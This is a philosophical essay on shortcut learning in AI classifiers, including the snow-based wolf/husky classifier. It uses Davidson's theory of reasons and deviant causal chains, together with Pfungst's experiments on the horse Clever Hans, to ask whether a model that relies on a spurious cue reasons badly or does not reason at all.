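# Shortcuts in AI models: deviant reasoning, bad reasoning or no reasoning at all

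## What is a shortcut, and what is it to have a reason?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual data but fails when conditions change, because it relies on a feature that only happens to go with the right answer. In the standard example, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's paper on explaining model predictions, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), an image classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People often say that such a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. This assumes that the model has reasons, and philosophers have argued for decades about what it takes to have a reason and to act on it. If a patch of snow can be a classifier's reason, a shortcut looks like poor reasoning, but if the snow is only a cause of the output, it is less clear that the classifier reasoned at all.

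Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked twenty training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran each photograph through Inception, an image-recognition network that Google had already trained, and took the output of an early layer. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weighs features and returns a probability, to those outputs. On sixty further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

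The exercise was meant to test LIME, a method introduced in the same paper for explaining a single prediction of any model. LIME divides an image into patches, hides different combinations of them, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model that holds only for images similar to that one. The patches with the greatest weight in the simple model are the explanation. For a husky that the classifier had labelled "wolf", those patches showed snow.

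Next, 27 graduate students, who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct. The two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf with no snow around it. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow or the background as a possible cue, though all 12 also had other guesses. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named the snow. The sample is small, as the paper notes, and since every student looked at the pictures twice, the second look may account for part of the change. Still, the rise from 12 to 25 is large, and it shows how easily even trained people miss a shortcut when most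 of the answers are right.

Retellings sometimes leave out that the classifier was deliberately built to take a shortcut. In UC Irvine's account of a talk by Singh, for example, a student put the classifier together in a few hours and it seemed to work until it turned out to be a snow detector. The omission matters a little, because a classifier built this way illustrates what a shortcut looks like but is not evidence of how often ordinary training produces one.

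### Which rules count as shortcuts

Ordinary training can produce shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

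Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by which data they work on, using the toy task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule that labels any picture with a white pixel a star fails even on the training pictures, since moons have white pixels too. A rule that memorises the training pictures works on those but fails on new pictures of the same kind, which is called overfitting. A rule based on location works on both, but does no better than random guessing once stars and moons can appear anywhere. Only a rule based on shape, the intended solution, still works then. Researchers call data that differ systematically from the training data "out-of-distribution". On this account, a shortcut is a rule that, like the location rule, works on the training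 data and similar test data but fails out of distribution.

A standard fully connected network, trained on the stars and moons, learned the location rule. Shape, location and even the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all separate the training pictures perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues observe that no network could infer from those pictures which rule people had in mind, and that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The same problem arises with the twenty photographs of wolves and huskies. A person who sees them knows that "wolf" is a word for a kind of animal, but the training procedure supplied only pictures and labels.

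A more recent definition, from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024), is based on what a rule relies on rather than how it performs. For any task, some input features are relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between any other feature and the answer is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when its decision relies on such a correlation. The spurious feature is the cue, and the relevant feature, such as the shape of the animal, is the core feature. Some spurious correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, appear in front of water more often than landbirds do. Others come from how someone collected the data, as they would if a photographer's signature appeared on all the waterbird pictures and no others. The perfect match of snow and wolves was of this second sort, because the researchers chose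 the pictures to produce it. Relevance also depends on the task. For someone sorting birds by habitat, the background is the core feature and the plumage is the cue.

The two definitions agree about the wolves, but the first can be applied using test results alone, while the second requires knowing what the model bases its decision on. To speak of what a decision is based on is already close to speaking of reasons. Steinmann and colleagues write that a model which relies on the background does not solve its task "based on the right reasons", and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe predictions "made for the wrong reasons". Neither group argues that the models have reasons. The wording may be a harmless figure of speech, as when a driver says the car refuses to start, or it may be literally true. The same uncertainty applies to the older name for the phenomenon, Clever Hans behaviour, which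 comes from a horse that took its answers from the faces of its questioners.

### Three senses of "reason"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "reason", which has at least three uses. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief, a decision or an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes it, roughly, as what favours or justifies an action in the judgement of a well-informed and impartial observer. A motivating reason is a consideration that the agent takes to favour the action and that guides her in doing it, even if it is a bad reason. In an example from the encyclopedia's earlier entry of the same name (2009), Galahad hates Paraguayans and sticks pins in their flag because an acquaintance, who wanted to make his hatred harmless, has persuaded him that this will destroy them. Nothing counts in favour of what Galahad does,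 but his reason for doing it is that the pins will destroy Paraguayans, and anyone who wants to understand him has to know that.

An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why something happened, whether or not an agent was involved. Rust can be the reason a bridge collapsed, although the bridge had no reasons of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* mention this broad sense, in which anything that features in an explanation counts as a reason. What people do can be explained this way too. The philosopher Sandis describes someone who smells fresh bread from a bakery, grows hungry, goes in and buys a loaf. The smell helps to explain the purchase, and in one sense it motivates the buyer, but it is not the buyer's reason for buying the bread. According to Sandis, this holds whether or not the buyer is aware of the smell's effect.

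The snow is plainly an explanatory reason. The classifier labelled the picture "wolf" because there was snow in it, and would have labelled it "husky" if the background had been dark. Whether the snow is a normative reason depends on the circumstances. For someone guessing the label of one of the twenty training photographs with the animal covered up, the snow would be excellent evidence, because it perfectly predicts the label in that set. For any other photograph it is weak evidence at best, and nearly worthless when the animal is in plain view. There is not much to dispute about whether the snow is a reason in either of these senses.

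The dispute is about the motivating reason. The snow may be to the classifier what the supposed power of the pins is to Galahad, a poor consideration but the one on which the answer rests. Or it may be what the smell of bread is to the buyer, or even what rust is to the bridge. The behaviour on the sixty test photographs fits both possibilities equally well, because it shows only that the output depends on snow.

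Most of the philosophical work concerns reasons for action, whereas a label is more like a judgement than a deed. Epistemologists ask what makes a belief rest on one consideration rather than another that the believer also has. They call this link the basing relation, and many of them explain it causally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* notes that some versions require only that the reason cause the belief in an appropriate way, on the ground that a belief can rest on a reason the person is not aware of. If that is right, the classifier's lack of awareness would not be enough to rule out the snow as its reason.

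### Causes that go astray

The causal approach goes back to the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who set it out in 1963. Davidson starts from the fact that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a man visits his aunt and has two reasons to do so, that she is lonely and that she is rich. He may have gone for only one of them, and on Davidson's account that is the one that caused him to go. A reason in this sense is a pair of attitudes, a favourable attitude towards some kind of result and a belief that the act will bring it about. In the stock example, which *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* also uses, someone flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on.

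This standard is fairly demanding for an image classifier. The snow in the photograph is not an attitude, so it could count as the model's reason only through some internal state that registers the snow and makes "wolf" the sensible answer from the model's point of view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports, most defenders of the causal theory think that a system has attitudes only if it has the right inner states with the right contents, and Davidson himself credited attitudes only to creatures with language. On his view, the wolf classifier would therefore have no reasons. Most of his successors have been less strict, and the causal part of the theory does not depend on his opinion about language.

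Davidson himself raised a well-known difficulty for the theory in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens and the other man falls. The climber had a reason to let go, and the reason caused his hold to loosen, but he did not let go for that reason, or on purpose at all. In a deviant causal chain like this one, a reason causes the very thing it favours, but in the wrong way for the thing to be done for that reason. *Deviant causal chains and causal processes* (2005) concludes that causation by a reason may be necessary for acting intentionally but cannot be sufficient. Davidson required that the chain "must follow the right sort of route", as Keil quotes him in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* The same difficulty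 arises for beliefs. *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* points out that there are many ways in which a person's reasons can cause a belief without the belief being based on them.

Causal chains can go astray at different points, and philosophers have several sets of labels for these cases that, as Keil warns, do not quite match. One set, from Myles Brand, appears in Mele's *Intentional Action and Wayward Causal Chains* (1987). Suppose a gunman shoots at a man and misses, but the noise sets off a stampede of wild pigs that kills the man. Brand calls this consequential waywardness because the chain goes astray after the act. He calls it antecedential waywardness when the chain goes astray between the agent's state of mind and the movement of the body, as with the climber.

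A classifier has no body whose movements could go wrong between decision and action, so the relevant deviance comes earlier. Antecedential deviance therefore has a narrower meaning here than it does for Brand. It is deviance between an agent's reasons and the forming of a decision or intention. The climber is not a clear case of it. In Davidson's version he never decides anything, and in the variant that Keil considers he loses control of his hands after he has formed the intention to let go.

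Mele's own example fits better. Fred is taking a multiple-choice test. He circles the letters of the answers he is sure of on the question sheet, meaning to copy them to the answer sheet later. On question 45 he is confident that the answer is the word "bee", which is printed next to the letter "a". His pencil slips and he circles "b", which by luck is correct. Later he sees the circled letter, forms the intention to give the right answer by filling in the space under "b", and fills it in. Everything runs normally from the intention onwards, and Fred gives the right answer, as he wanted to. But he does not give it intentionally, because, as Mele says, it is too accidental. The error occurred before the intention existed, when his confidence about "bee" led him to circle "b". Mele calls this tertiary waywardness, since it falls under neither of Brand's headings. The example does not fit the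 definition above perfectly, because Fred's belief about the word favoured the letter "a". His reasons did favour giving the correct answer, which he managed by accident.

Fred's reasoning can go astray only because he has a belief about the answer and a wish to get it right, which lead to an intention through a slip. When the classifier correctly labels an image of a wolf on snow "wolf", is the snow a reason the model has, or only a cause of its answer? If it is only a cause, does the model have any reason that the path to its answer could have strayed from?

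## When would a shortcut output be deviant rather than merely caused?

If the snow is only a cause of the label "wolf", a short argument seems to show that the label cannot be deviant.

1. An output is deviant only if the model has a reason that favours the output and helps to cause it, but in the wrong way.
2. When a model takes a shortcut, the cue causes the output.
3. The cue is not a reason the model has.
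4. So the cue is not the reason that deviance requires.
5. So the output is not deviant.

Step 1 extends the idea of a deviant causal chain from actions to outputs. The philosopher Bill Brewer points out that when an action is caused deviantly, the belief or desire still lets us understand what the person does as rational, even though she does not act for that reason. A cue that is not a reason for the output does not let us understand the output as rational.

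But step 5 does not follow from step 4, which rules out only one candidate for the reason. The nervousness that loosens the climber's grip is not a reason to let go, yet his case is the standard example of deviance. It counts as deviant because he also has a want and a belief that favour letting go, and these made him nervous. *Action*, the book that contains *Deviant causal chains and causal processes*, has a similar example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man wants his uncle dead, and the wish upsets him so badly that he runs over and kills a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. His agitation is not a reason to run anyone over. Deviant chains often pass through something that is not a reason, and a cue could be a link of that kind.

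The argument therefore also needs the premise that no other reason of the model's both favours the output and helps to cause it. This is very likely true of the wolf classifier, which computes a weighted sum of numbers from an early layer of Inception. Those numbers do not affect one another on the way to the label, so no response to the animal could have worked through the response to snow. In a deep network, each layer acts on the next, so a reason in an earlier layer is more likely to have worked through the shortcut. Whether there is such a reason depends on the network.

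Even if step 3 is false and the snow is a reason the classifier has, the label is not deviant if the snow produces it in the normal way. A person who believed that only wolves go out in snow, and guessed the animal from the background, would be reasoning from a false belief, but the belief would still lead to the guess in the normal way. The label would be deviant only if the snow were a reason and produced the label by accident, for instance if registering the snow caused an arithmetic fault that happened to result in "wolf".

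Philosophers disagree about what makes a route normal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, Davidson doubted that anyone could spell it out, because a full account would yield strict laws linking mental states to physical events, which he thought did not exist. Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, is more hopeful and favours "reliability" accounts, on which an intention produces an action in the right way if the same path regularly gives similar results in similar circumstances. He is writing about intentions and actions, but if his account can be extended to labels, the route from snow to "wolf" is normal for this classifier, which followed the same rule on all sixty test photographs.

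### Five paths from a wolf on snow to "wolf"

A network turns a photograph into successive lists of numbers called activations, and a state of the network is a pattern in those numbers. Here, the snow state is the pattern that varies with snow in the picture, and the shape state is a pattern that varies with the animal's shape. A model could correctly label a wolf on snow "wolf" in at least five ways.

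| What the cue or the good reason is doing | Path to the label | Deviant? |
|---|---|---|
| The cue is a bad motivating reason | The snow state counts, for the model, in favour of "wolf" and produces the label | No |
| A good reason takes a wayward route | The shape state favours "wolf" but produces the label only by setting off the snow state | Yes |
| A good reason is idle | The shape state favours "wolf", but the snow state produces the label without it | No |
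| The cue is a mental cause but not a reason | The snow state is about snow and produces the label without counting in its favour | No, though perhaps irrational |
| The causation is non-rational | Brightness in the picture produces the label through states that are not about anything | No |

The snow state can be a bad motivating reason only if it functions as a belief. In Davidson's 1963 paper, *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, a woman steps on a man's toes in revenge because she believes that he stepped on hers, and the belief explains her act whether or not it is true. Likewise, the snow state could explain the label "wolf" even when only a light background had set it off. Davidson also describes how lasting attitudes combine with a momentary event. A driver has standing purposes and habits, and he raises his arm to signal when he notices his turn. In a network, the learned weights would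 correspond to the driver's purposes and habits, and the snow state to his noticing the turn. The weight that connects the snow state to the label would then function as a belief that snow goes with wolves.

A model like this reasons badly by our standards, but it need not be incoherent. Davidson makes this distinction in "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), reprinted in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He writes that belief in astrology may be irrational in some sense, but can have an ordinary explanation if the believer bases it on what he takes to be evidence. He is puzzled instead by inconsistency among one person's own attitudes. Nothing in the twenty training photographs conflicted with the rule that snow means wolf, so a classifier that follows the rule has no such inconsistency, and inferring the rule from those photographs alone is not unreasonable.

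The wayward route is the only one of these paths that fits the strict definition of deviance. A photograph of a wolf produces a shape state, which favours the label "wolf" but affects the label only by triggering the snow state. The snow state corresponds to the climber's nerves. A researcher could test for this path with a photograph of a wolf on bare ground. If the model used the path, it would label the photograph "wolf", and suppressing either state would change the label. The wolf classifier does not behave like this, since it labelled a wolf with no snow around it "husky".

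Such a path also probably would not stay deviant if a network used it all the time. If the shape state set off the snow state in every picture of a wolf, the route would be regular, and the "snow state" would be responding to wolves as well as to snow. A reliability account would treat this route as normal and only accidents as deviant. Yashin gives an example of such an accident, involving a brain–computer interface that turns recordings of brain activity into commands. A user intends to select an image on a screen and move it to a folder. She happens to blink, which distorts the recording, and the interface picks the right command only because of the distortion. Without her intention the interface would not have selected the image, but Yashin denies that she controlled the selection.

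The equivalent in a network would be a shape state too weak to determine the label by itself, and a patch of glare that happens to activate the snow state, which adds enough to determine it. This could happen with a single output, but it is hard to see how it could be a shortcut, because a shortcut is a rule that works across the usual data. Someone who rejects reliability accounts could reply that a climber whose nerves failed him every time he thought of letting go would still not be letting go on purpose. If that is right, a causal path can be regular and still deviant, so a network could have a deviant shortcut.

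A good reason can also be present without having any effect, as when a man's aunt is lonely but he visits her only for her money. In a network, the photograph would produce both the shape state and the snow state, but only the snow state would affect the label. Erasing the shape state would change nothing, and researchers have found networks that encode core features without making much use of them. But this test can mislead, because the shape state might be a backup cause, with either state enough to produce the label without the other. Separately erasing only the snow state would distinguish the two cases. If the shape state has no effect on the label, the output is not deviant, since deviance requires the good reason to be among the causes.

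There may still be something wrong with a model if its good reasons don't affect its output. Davidson counts a person as irrational if he has a sufficient reason to change his mind and it does not lead him to do so. If a classifier labels a husky on snow "wolf" while an internal state that represents the animal's shape has no effect on the label, that state would be such a reason, in favor of "husky". But the classifier would be irrational only if the state is a reason it has, and not just information that a researcher could find in it. We would not call someone irrational for ignoring proof that she is wrong if it were in an unopened letter on her desk.

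### Causes that are mental but not reasons

Davidson argues that in ordinary explanations by reasons, a belief or desire causes what it explains, and its content gives that thing some rational support. The kind of irrationality that interests him arises when the belief or desire is still a cause but the rational support is missing or distorted. His simplest example is a young man whose strong wish to have well-shaped calves causes him to believe that he has them, although the wish is no evidence for the belief.

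The young man's case comes close to deviance. He would enjoy having the belief, so he has a reason to want it, and his wish brings it about. But the wish doesn't support what he believes, and a belief needs that kind of support. The classifier doesn't even have a wish. Its snow state is at best about snow, and it does not make the label "wolf" desirable.

Davidson thinks a mental state can cause another in the same person without being a reason for it only if the mind has partly independent parts. Each part has its own structure of beliefs, expectations and desires, and is more consistent than the whole mind. A state in one part can then affect another part as a mere cause. The corresponding path in a network would need two partly separate routes to the label. One would weigh the animal's shape, and the other would run from the background to the output and override that weighing without being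 part of it. Each route would also need its own structure of attitudes, which a weighted sum of numbers from one layer does not have.

The philosopher John Heil offers a simpler account of irrationality than Davidson's, one that doesn't require a divided mind. On Heil's view, someone who insults another person against his own better judgement may just have a desire whose force is out of proportion to the low rank he gives it. Amen defends Davidson in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, replying that this explains how a person comes to act against his judgement but not what makes doing so irrational, which is that he violates his own principle of acting on his best judgement. In Amen's version, the desire is both a reason that other reasons outweigh and a bare cause that pushes the principle aside.

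Heil's account requires the agent to rank a desire in one way while the desire moves him to a different degree. The wolf classifier's only "assessment" of the snow is the weight its regression gives the snow, so the snow's influence cannot be out of proportion to that assessment. We can say that the snow has more influence than it deserves, but only by the standard of someone who knows that huskies go out in snow. A model would be a better candidate for irrationality if it contained a separate estimate that snow is weak evidence of a wolf, and its label followed the snow anyway.

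Davidson also admits that a mental cause can fail to be a reason without any irrationality, as when humming a tune helps someone remember a name. This is probably the closest human parallel to the model's use of snow. Snow and wolves appeared together in training, and afterwards snow triggers the label "wolf". On this interpretation, the label would be an association and could not be criticised as reasoning.

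Non-rational causation is even further from reasoning. When a bird flies past and causes someone to believe that a bird, or an aeroplane, is flying past, Davidson says, no question of rationality arises about the cause, because the bird is not a state with content. He also counts blind forces as non-rational, and says it would be a mistake to call them irrational. If the classifier worked this way, bright pixels would lead to the label through a series of numbers, none of which would be about snow, just as the length of a shadow is not about the sun.

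This path and the path of a bad motivating reason look the same in a diagram. In both, the photograph produces a pattern, the pattern produces the label, and suppressing the pattern changes the label. Experiments that trace causes can show whether a shape state is idle or works through the snow state, but they cannot by themselves show whether the snow state is a reason, an association or a blind cause. Davidson's view of the mind helps explain why. He holds that the same event can have both a mental and a physical description, and that its causes and effects do not depend on which we use. A purely physical description, such as a complete list of a network's activations and weights, leaves out the contents that would make one state a reason for another.

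### "Deviant" in a looser sense

Someone might object that this use of "deviant" is too strict. Geirhos and colleagues contrast shortcuts with the intended solution, and in ordinary English a process that departs from the intended route is deviant. In that sense, every unwanted shortcut is deviant, whether or not the model has reasons.

This is a good use of the word, but it describes how the model relates to what people wanted. Keil similarly says that nothing in nature separates normal causal chains from deviant ones, just as nothing in nature separates a medicine's main effects from its side effects. A side effect is an effect that nobody wanted. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin wanted the wolf classifier to rely on the snow, and it did, so in the looser sense it was not deviant. If someone else had trained an identical network on the same photographs to get a wolf detector, that network would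 have been deviant, even though every number in it would have been the same.

Two attempts to make the looser sense more precise both have problems. The first is to call a chain deviant when it departs from a plan. Keil objects that plans never specify everything, and that every course of events departs from them a little without being deviant. The problem is worse in machine learning, because people who train an image classifier often have no plan for how it should recognise an animal, beyond a hope that it will look at the animal. The second, which Keil takes from the philosopher David Armstrong, is to compare deviance with a computer that gives a result because its internal processes have become disorganised. A shortcut is not a malfunction of this kind, because the training procedure found a rule that fitted the labels and the network applied it correctly.

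Keil also considers an intention to bring something about by any route, which he calls "stoic". He doubts that such intentions exist, because they would blur the difference between what we do and what happens to us. A training procedure that scores only the labels resembles a stoic intention, though it is not an intention. The score is the same whether the network reached "wolf" from the animal or from the snow, so no route is deviant by that standard. Many routes do depart from what people hoped for, but this doesn't show that the network had reasons, just as water leaking through a dyke departs from the route the engineers planned without having reasons.

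### Reasons that belong to the designers

Another way to resist the argument is to look for the missing reason outside the model. Designers train a pneumonia detector because they want it to flag scans that show pneumonia. Suppose it flags such a scan because of a metal token that identifies the hospital. The designers' reason has then helped to cause the result it favours, but in a way they did not intend. If the reason in step 1 need not be the model's own, this is a deviant causal chain.

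The detector probably does involve a deviant causal chain, but the deviance lies in what the designers achieved. They collected the scans and trained the network on purpose, and the chain went astray after that, as it did for the gunman whose shot missed and stampeded the wild pigs. This is consequential waywardness, which does not imply that anything went astray between the model's reasons and its output, or that the model had any reasons. The designers would have been just as lucky if the detector were a purely mechanical device.

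The designers' reasons also do not become the model's just by causing what it does. In an example of Davidson's, a gardener who wants his neighbour to come into his garden grows a beautiful flower there, and she comes in to look at it. His desire caused her to come, but it was not her reason for coming, and she may have known nothing about it. The neighbour clearly had a reason of her own, but the example does not show whether a classifier has one, which is the point in dispute.

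A more ambitious version of the objection treats the person and the machine as a single system, and Yashin compares such cases in the most detail. In one case, an interface misreads the user's brain activity, but a second error inside the interface cancels the first and the right command goes through. Yashin regards this as deviant. In another, someone has attached a module to a perfect interface, and the module sometimes swaps one command for another. On one occasion the swap fails, so the right command goes through. Yashin thinks that this time the user simply acts. Both outcomes depend on a malfunction outside the user's body, and she can't tell them apart. They differ in whether the malfunction occurs inside the system that enables her to act, which includes the interface but not the added module. A theory of deviance for machines therefore needs to define where the system ends.

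A photographer who sorts her pictures with a classifier could form a system with it in the same way, with her wish to find the wolves as the reason. Whether a correct label reached her by a deviant route would then depend on whether the snow rule was part of that system's normal working or a fault in it. But an interface carries out an intention that the user already has about a particular image, whereas the photographer consults the classifier because she has not yet decided what is in the picture. Her wish is a reason to give whichever label is correct. It is a reason to label this photograph "wolf" rather than "husky" only because the animal is a wolf, and that fact plays no part in how the classifier reaches the label.

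## Did Clever Hans act for a reason?

The horse that gave Clever Hans behaviour its name is a good test of what it takes for a cue to be a reason. Unlike the wolf classifier, which has no obvious wish that a correct label would satisfy, the horse wanted something, and an investigator recorded in detail what the horse did to get it.

Hans was a horse owned by von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, who taught him for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters, and rewarded him with bread and carrots. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. When asked to add two-fifths and a half, he tapped nine times and then ten. He spelled words by tapping out the row and place of each letter on the chart. Fraud seemed unlikely, because von Osten charged no admission and Hans also answered other people when his master was away. In September 1904, thirteen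 men, including a circus manager who knew the usual methods of signalling to animals, reported that they had found no tricks.

The psychologist Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, a book first published in German in 1907, describes the experiments that explained the performance.

### Cards, blinkers and a movement of the head

Pfungst began by asking Hans questions whose answers no person present knew. He showed the horse numbers on cards that nobody else could see. In another test, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear, Pfungst whispered a second, and they asked Hans for the sum. Pfungst mixed these trials with others in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame Hans's failures on tiredness or a bad mood.

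| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Picking out a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans therefore depended on something the questioner did. To find out whether he was using his eyes, Pfungst fitted him with large blinkers. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not. He wore the blinkers in both cases, so discomfort cannot explain the difference.

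Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner would lean forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans would begin to tap. When Hans reached the expected number, the questioner's head would jerk slightly upwards, and Hans would swing his foot back to its starting place. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst had done it himself before he discovered the signal, and he still found it hard to stop afterwards. He noticed that he grew tense as the taps approached the right number, and that his head jerked when the tension was released.

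Two observers with stopwatches checked whether the jerk came before the horse's response. For Pfungst and another regular questioner, it nearly always did. For von Osten, it came first in more than half of the trials in only three of six series. Pfungst attributes this to von Osten's small movements and the observers' limited practice.

Pfungst got much stronger evidence by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for three plus four and did not move until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results. Hans would even start tapping when Pfungst leaned over to write a note.

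### One event under two descriptions

Suppose von Osten asks for seven plus four, and Hans stops after eleven taps. Hans had no arithmetical reason to stop there, since he could not add or even count. But correct answers earned him food, and von Osten kept him hungry on low rations. Pfungst concludes that the desire for food was his only effective motive. If Hans wanted a carrot and had learned that stopping when von Osten's head went up would get him one, he had something close to the pair of attitudes that Davidson calls a reason.

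Whether Hans acted for a reason depends on how we describe what he did. Davidson (1963) gives the example of someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. These are descriptions of one action, and the person's reason explains it as turning on the light but not as alerting the prowler. Similarly, Hans's stopping and his giving the sum were one event. The questioner's movement and the prospect of food may have been his reason for stopping, but they were not a reason for giving the answer "eleven", because nothing suggests that Hans understood he was answering a question.

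Even "he stopped at eleven" probably attributes too much to Hans. If the jerk came a little late, he had already raised his foot for another tap, and he pulled it back in mid-air. If it came later still, he tapped once too often. Pfungst infers that Hans never knew in advance which tap would be the last. He may have had a reason to stop at that moment, but not to stop at a particular number.

On this description, there was nothing wrong with Hans's reason. The movement really did indicate when stopping would bring food, whereas Galahad's pins did nothing to Paraguayans. Hans may have stopped for a good reason, but he had no reason for giving the sum. Saying that he gave the right answer for the wrong reason confuses these two descriptions of what he did.

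Hans's part was not deviant either, since his wish for food led him to stop in the usual way, but the questioner's part was. Von Osten believed that the answer was eleven and badly wanted Hans to stop there. This made him tense, and at the eleventh tap the tension broke, his head jerked, and Hans stopped. Von Osten's state of mind caused what he wanted, but he did not stop the horse on purpose, just as the climber did not drop his companion on purpose. Pfungst did stop Hans on purpose once he had learned to make the movement deliberately.

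This is awkward for the reliability accounts that Yashin favours. Von Osten got correct answers about nine times in ten, through a route he didn't know about. If that reliability were enough to make the route normal, he would have been stopping Hans on purpose. A defender of reliability could reply that von Osten wanted the horse to stop but never intended to stop him, so there was no intention for the route to carry out. But if this is a case of deviance, it is a real counterpart to the imagined climber whose nerves fail him every time.

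### Can a horse have reasons?

The argument so far assumes that a horse can have reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* describes two arguments Descartes made that animals lack thought and reason, one based on language and the other on action. A horse that could spell would have seriously challenged the first, but Pfungst's experiments showed that Hans could not. Pfungst did not think this justified a return to Descartes's view of animals as machines. He thought that Hans lacked concepts, but that horses probably perceive, remember, learn from experience, and feel pleasure and pain.

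In *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003), the philosopher Susan Hurley argues that this kind of mind can be enough. Animals can have reasons for action that are tied to a particular context, even if they lack full conceptual abilities. For example, an animal might be able to follow a rule when its choices are marked with symbols, but not when it can see the food itself. For a reason to be the animal's own, Hurley requires holism and the possibility of making mistakes. Holism means roughly that what the animal does depends on several of its attitudes together, so the same belief would lead to a different act if the animal wanted something else. She does not require "inferential promiscuity", the ability to combine any belief with any other to reach new conclusions.

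Hans does fairly well on holism, because he did different things in different situations to keep the questioner in view. He strained to see past the blinkers, and when people tried to tie him he raved and tore at the lines, which he had never done before. One day Pfungst stood farther back than his usual place at Hans's shoulder, and Hans backed up until he had his usual view. This is easier to understand if Hans was trying to get something than if the questioner's head jerk simply triggered him to stop tapping. It is not proof, because food could have reinforced each of these habits separately.

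It is harder to say whether Hans could make mistakes. Pfungst blames nearly all the wrong answers on questioners who lost concentration or moved too early or too late. But when someone in front of or beside the questioner made a movement like the questioner's, Hans was disturbed in 10 of 13 trials. If he was watching for the sign that it was time to stop and be fed, he mistook another movement for it. A sceptic would say that he merely responded to a similar sight, and that we call it a mistake only because we have already assumed he had a purpose.

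The sceptic can also use Pfungst's reconstruction of how Hans learned. Von Osten would set up three pins, ask for three taps and bend down to watch. At the third tap he would unknowingly straighten up, which startled Hans and sometimes made him stop. Hans got a carrot only when he stopped. On this view, rewarding Hans many times led him to associate the sight of the movement with stopping, and the sight alone could then make him stop. The carrots would explain why he stopped, but he would not be stopping in order to get one. This leaves open whether an association could also amount to an inference.

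Suppose Hans had eaten so many carrots that he no longer wanted any. If he tapped and stopped out of habit, he should have carried on as before, at least for a while. If he did it for the carrots, he should have quickly lost interest. Pfungst was looking for the signal Hans responded to, and his trials do not show whether Hans acted out of habit or for the carrots. Hans's efforts to see the questioner make it more likely that he had a reason to stop, but they are not conclusive.

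Some philosophers think the sceptic demands too much. Hans-Johann Glock argues in *Can Animals Act for Reasons?* (2009) that animals can act in the light of reasons, if we take reasons to be facts rather than mental states. Hans's reason would then be that the man had raised his head. Hans would have to notice this and respond to it, but he would not need any thoughts about reasons. Martin Niederl also argues that acting "in the light of" a reason is less demanding than it sounds. On the explicit analyses he discusses, it means only that the reason can explain the action as the agent's own reason.

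This leaves open what makes a reason the agent's own. In Sandis's example, the smell of bread explains why someone buys a loaf, but it isn't the buyer's reason. The smell works by making the buyer hungry, whereas Hans was already hungry and the movement showed him when stopping would get him fed. The movement was relevant to what he wanted, which is a good ground for treating it as his reason and not just as a cause.

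*Folk Psychology Under Stress* (2003), Peter Godfrey-Smith's reply to Hurley, raises a more basic problem. Hurley relies on a refined version of folk psychology, our everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, but philosophers disagree about whether its categories are meant to refer to parts of the mind's causal organisation. If they are, Hans had a reason only if something inside him played the causal role of a belief that stopping brings food. If they are just a way of making sense of behaviour, his persistent efforts to see the questioner may be enough to show that he had a reason.

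### The horse and the classifier

Pathak, Gupta and Jain, in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026), defend the comparison between Hans and AI models because neither is aware of itself, and neither can tell real causes from spurious features unless people step in and check. This doesn't describe Hans very well. He could lack self-awareness and still have reasons if, as some causal accounts of basing allow, a reason can work without the agent being aware of it. He also had no trouble finding the relevant feature, since the man's head is the core feature for a horse that wants carrots, and the wooden pins are a distraction.

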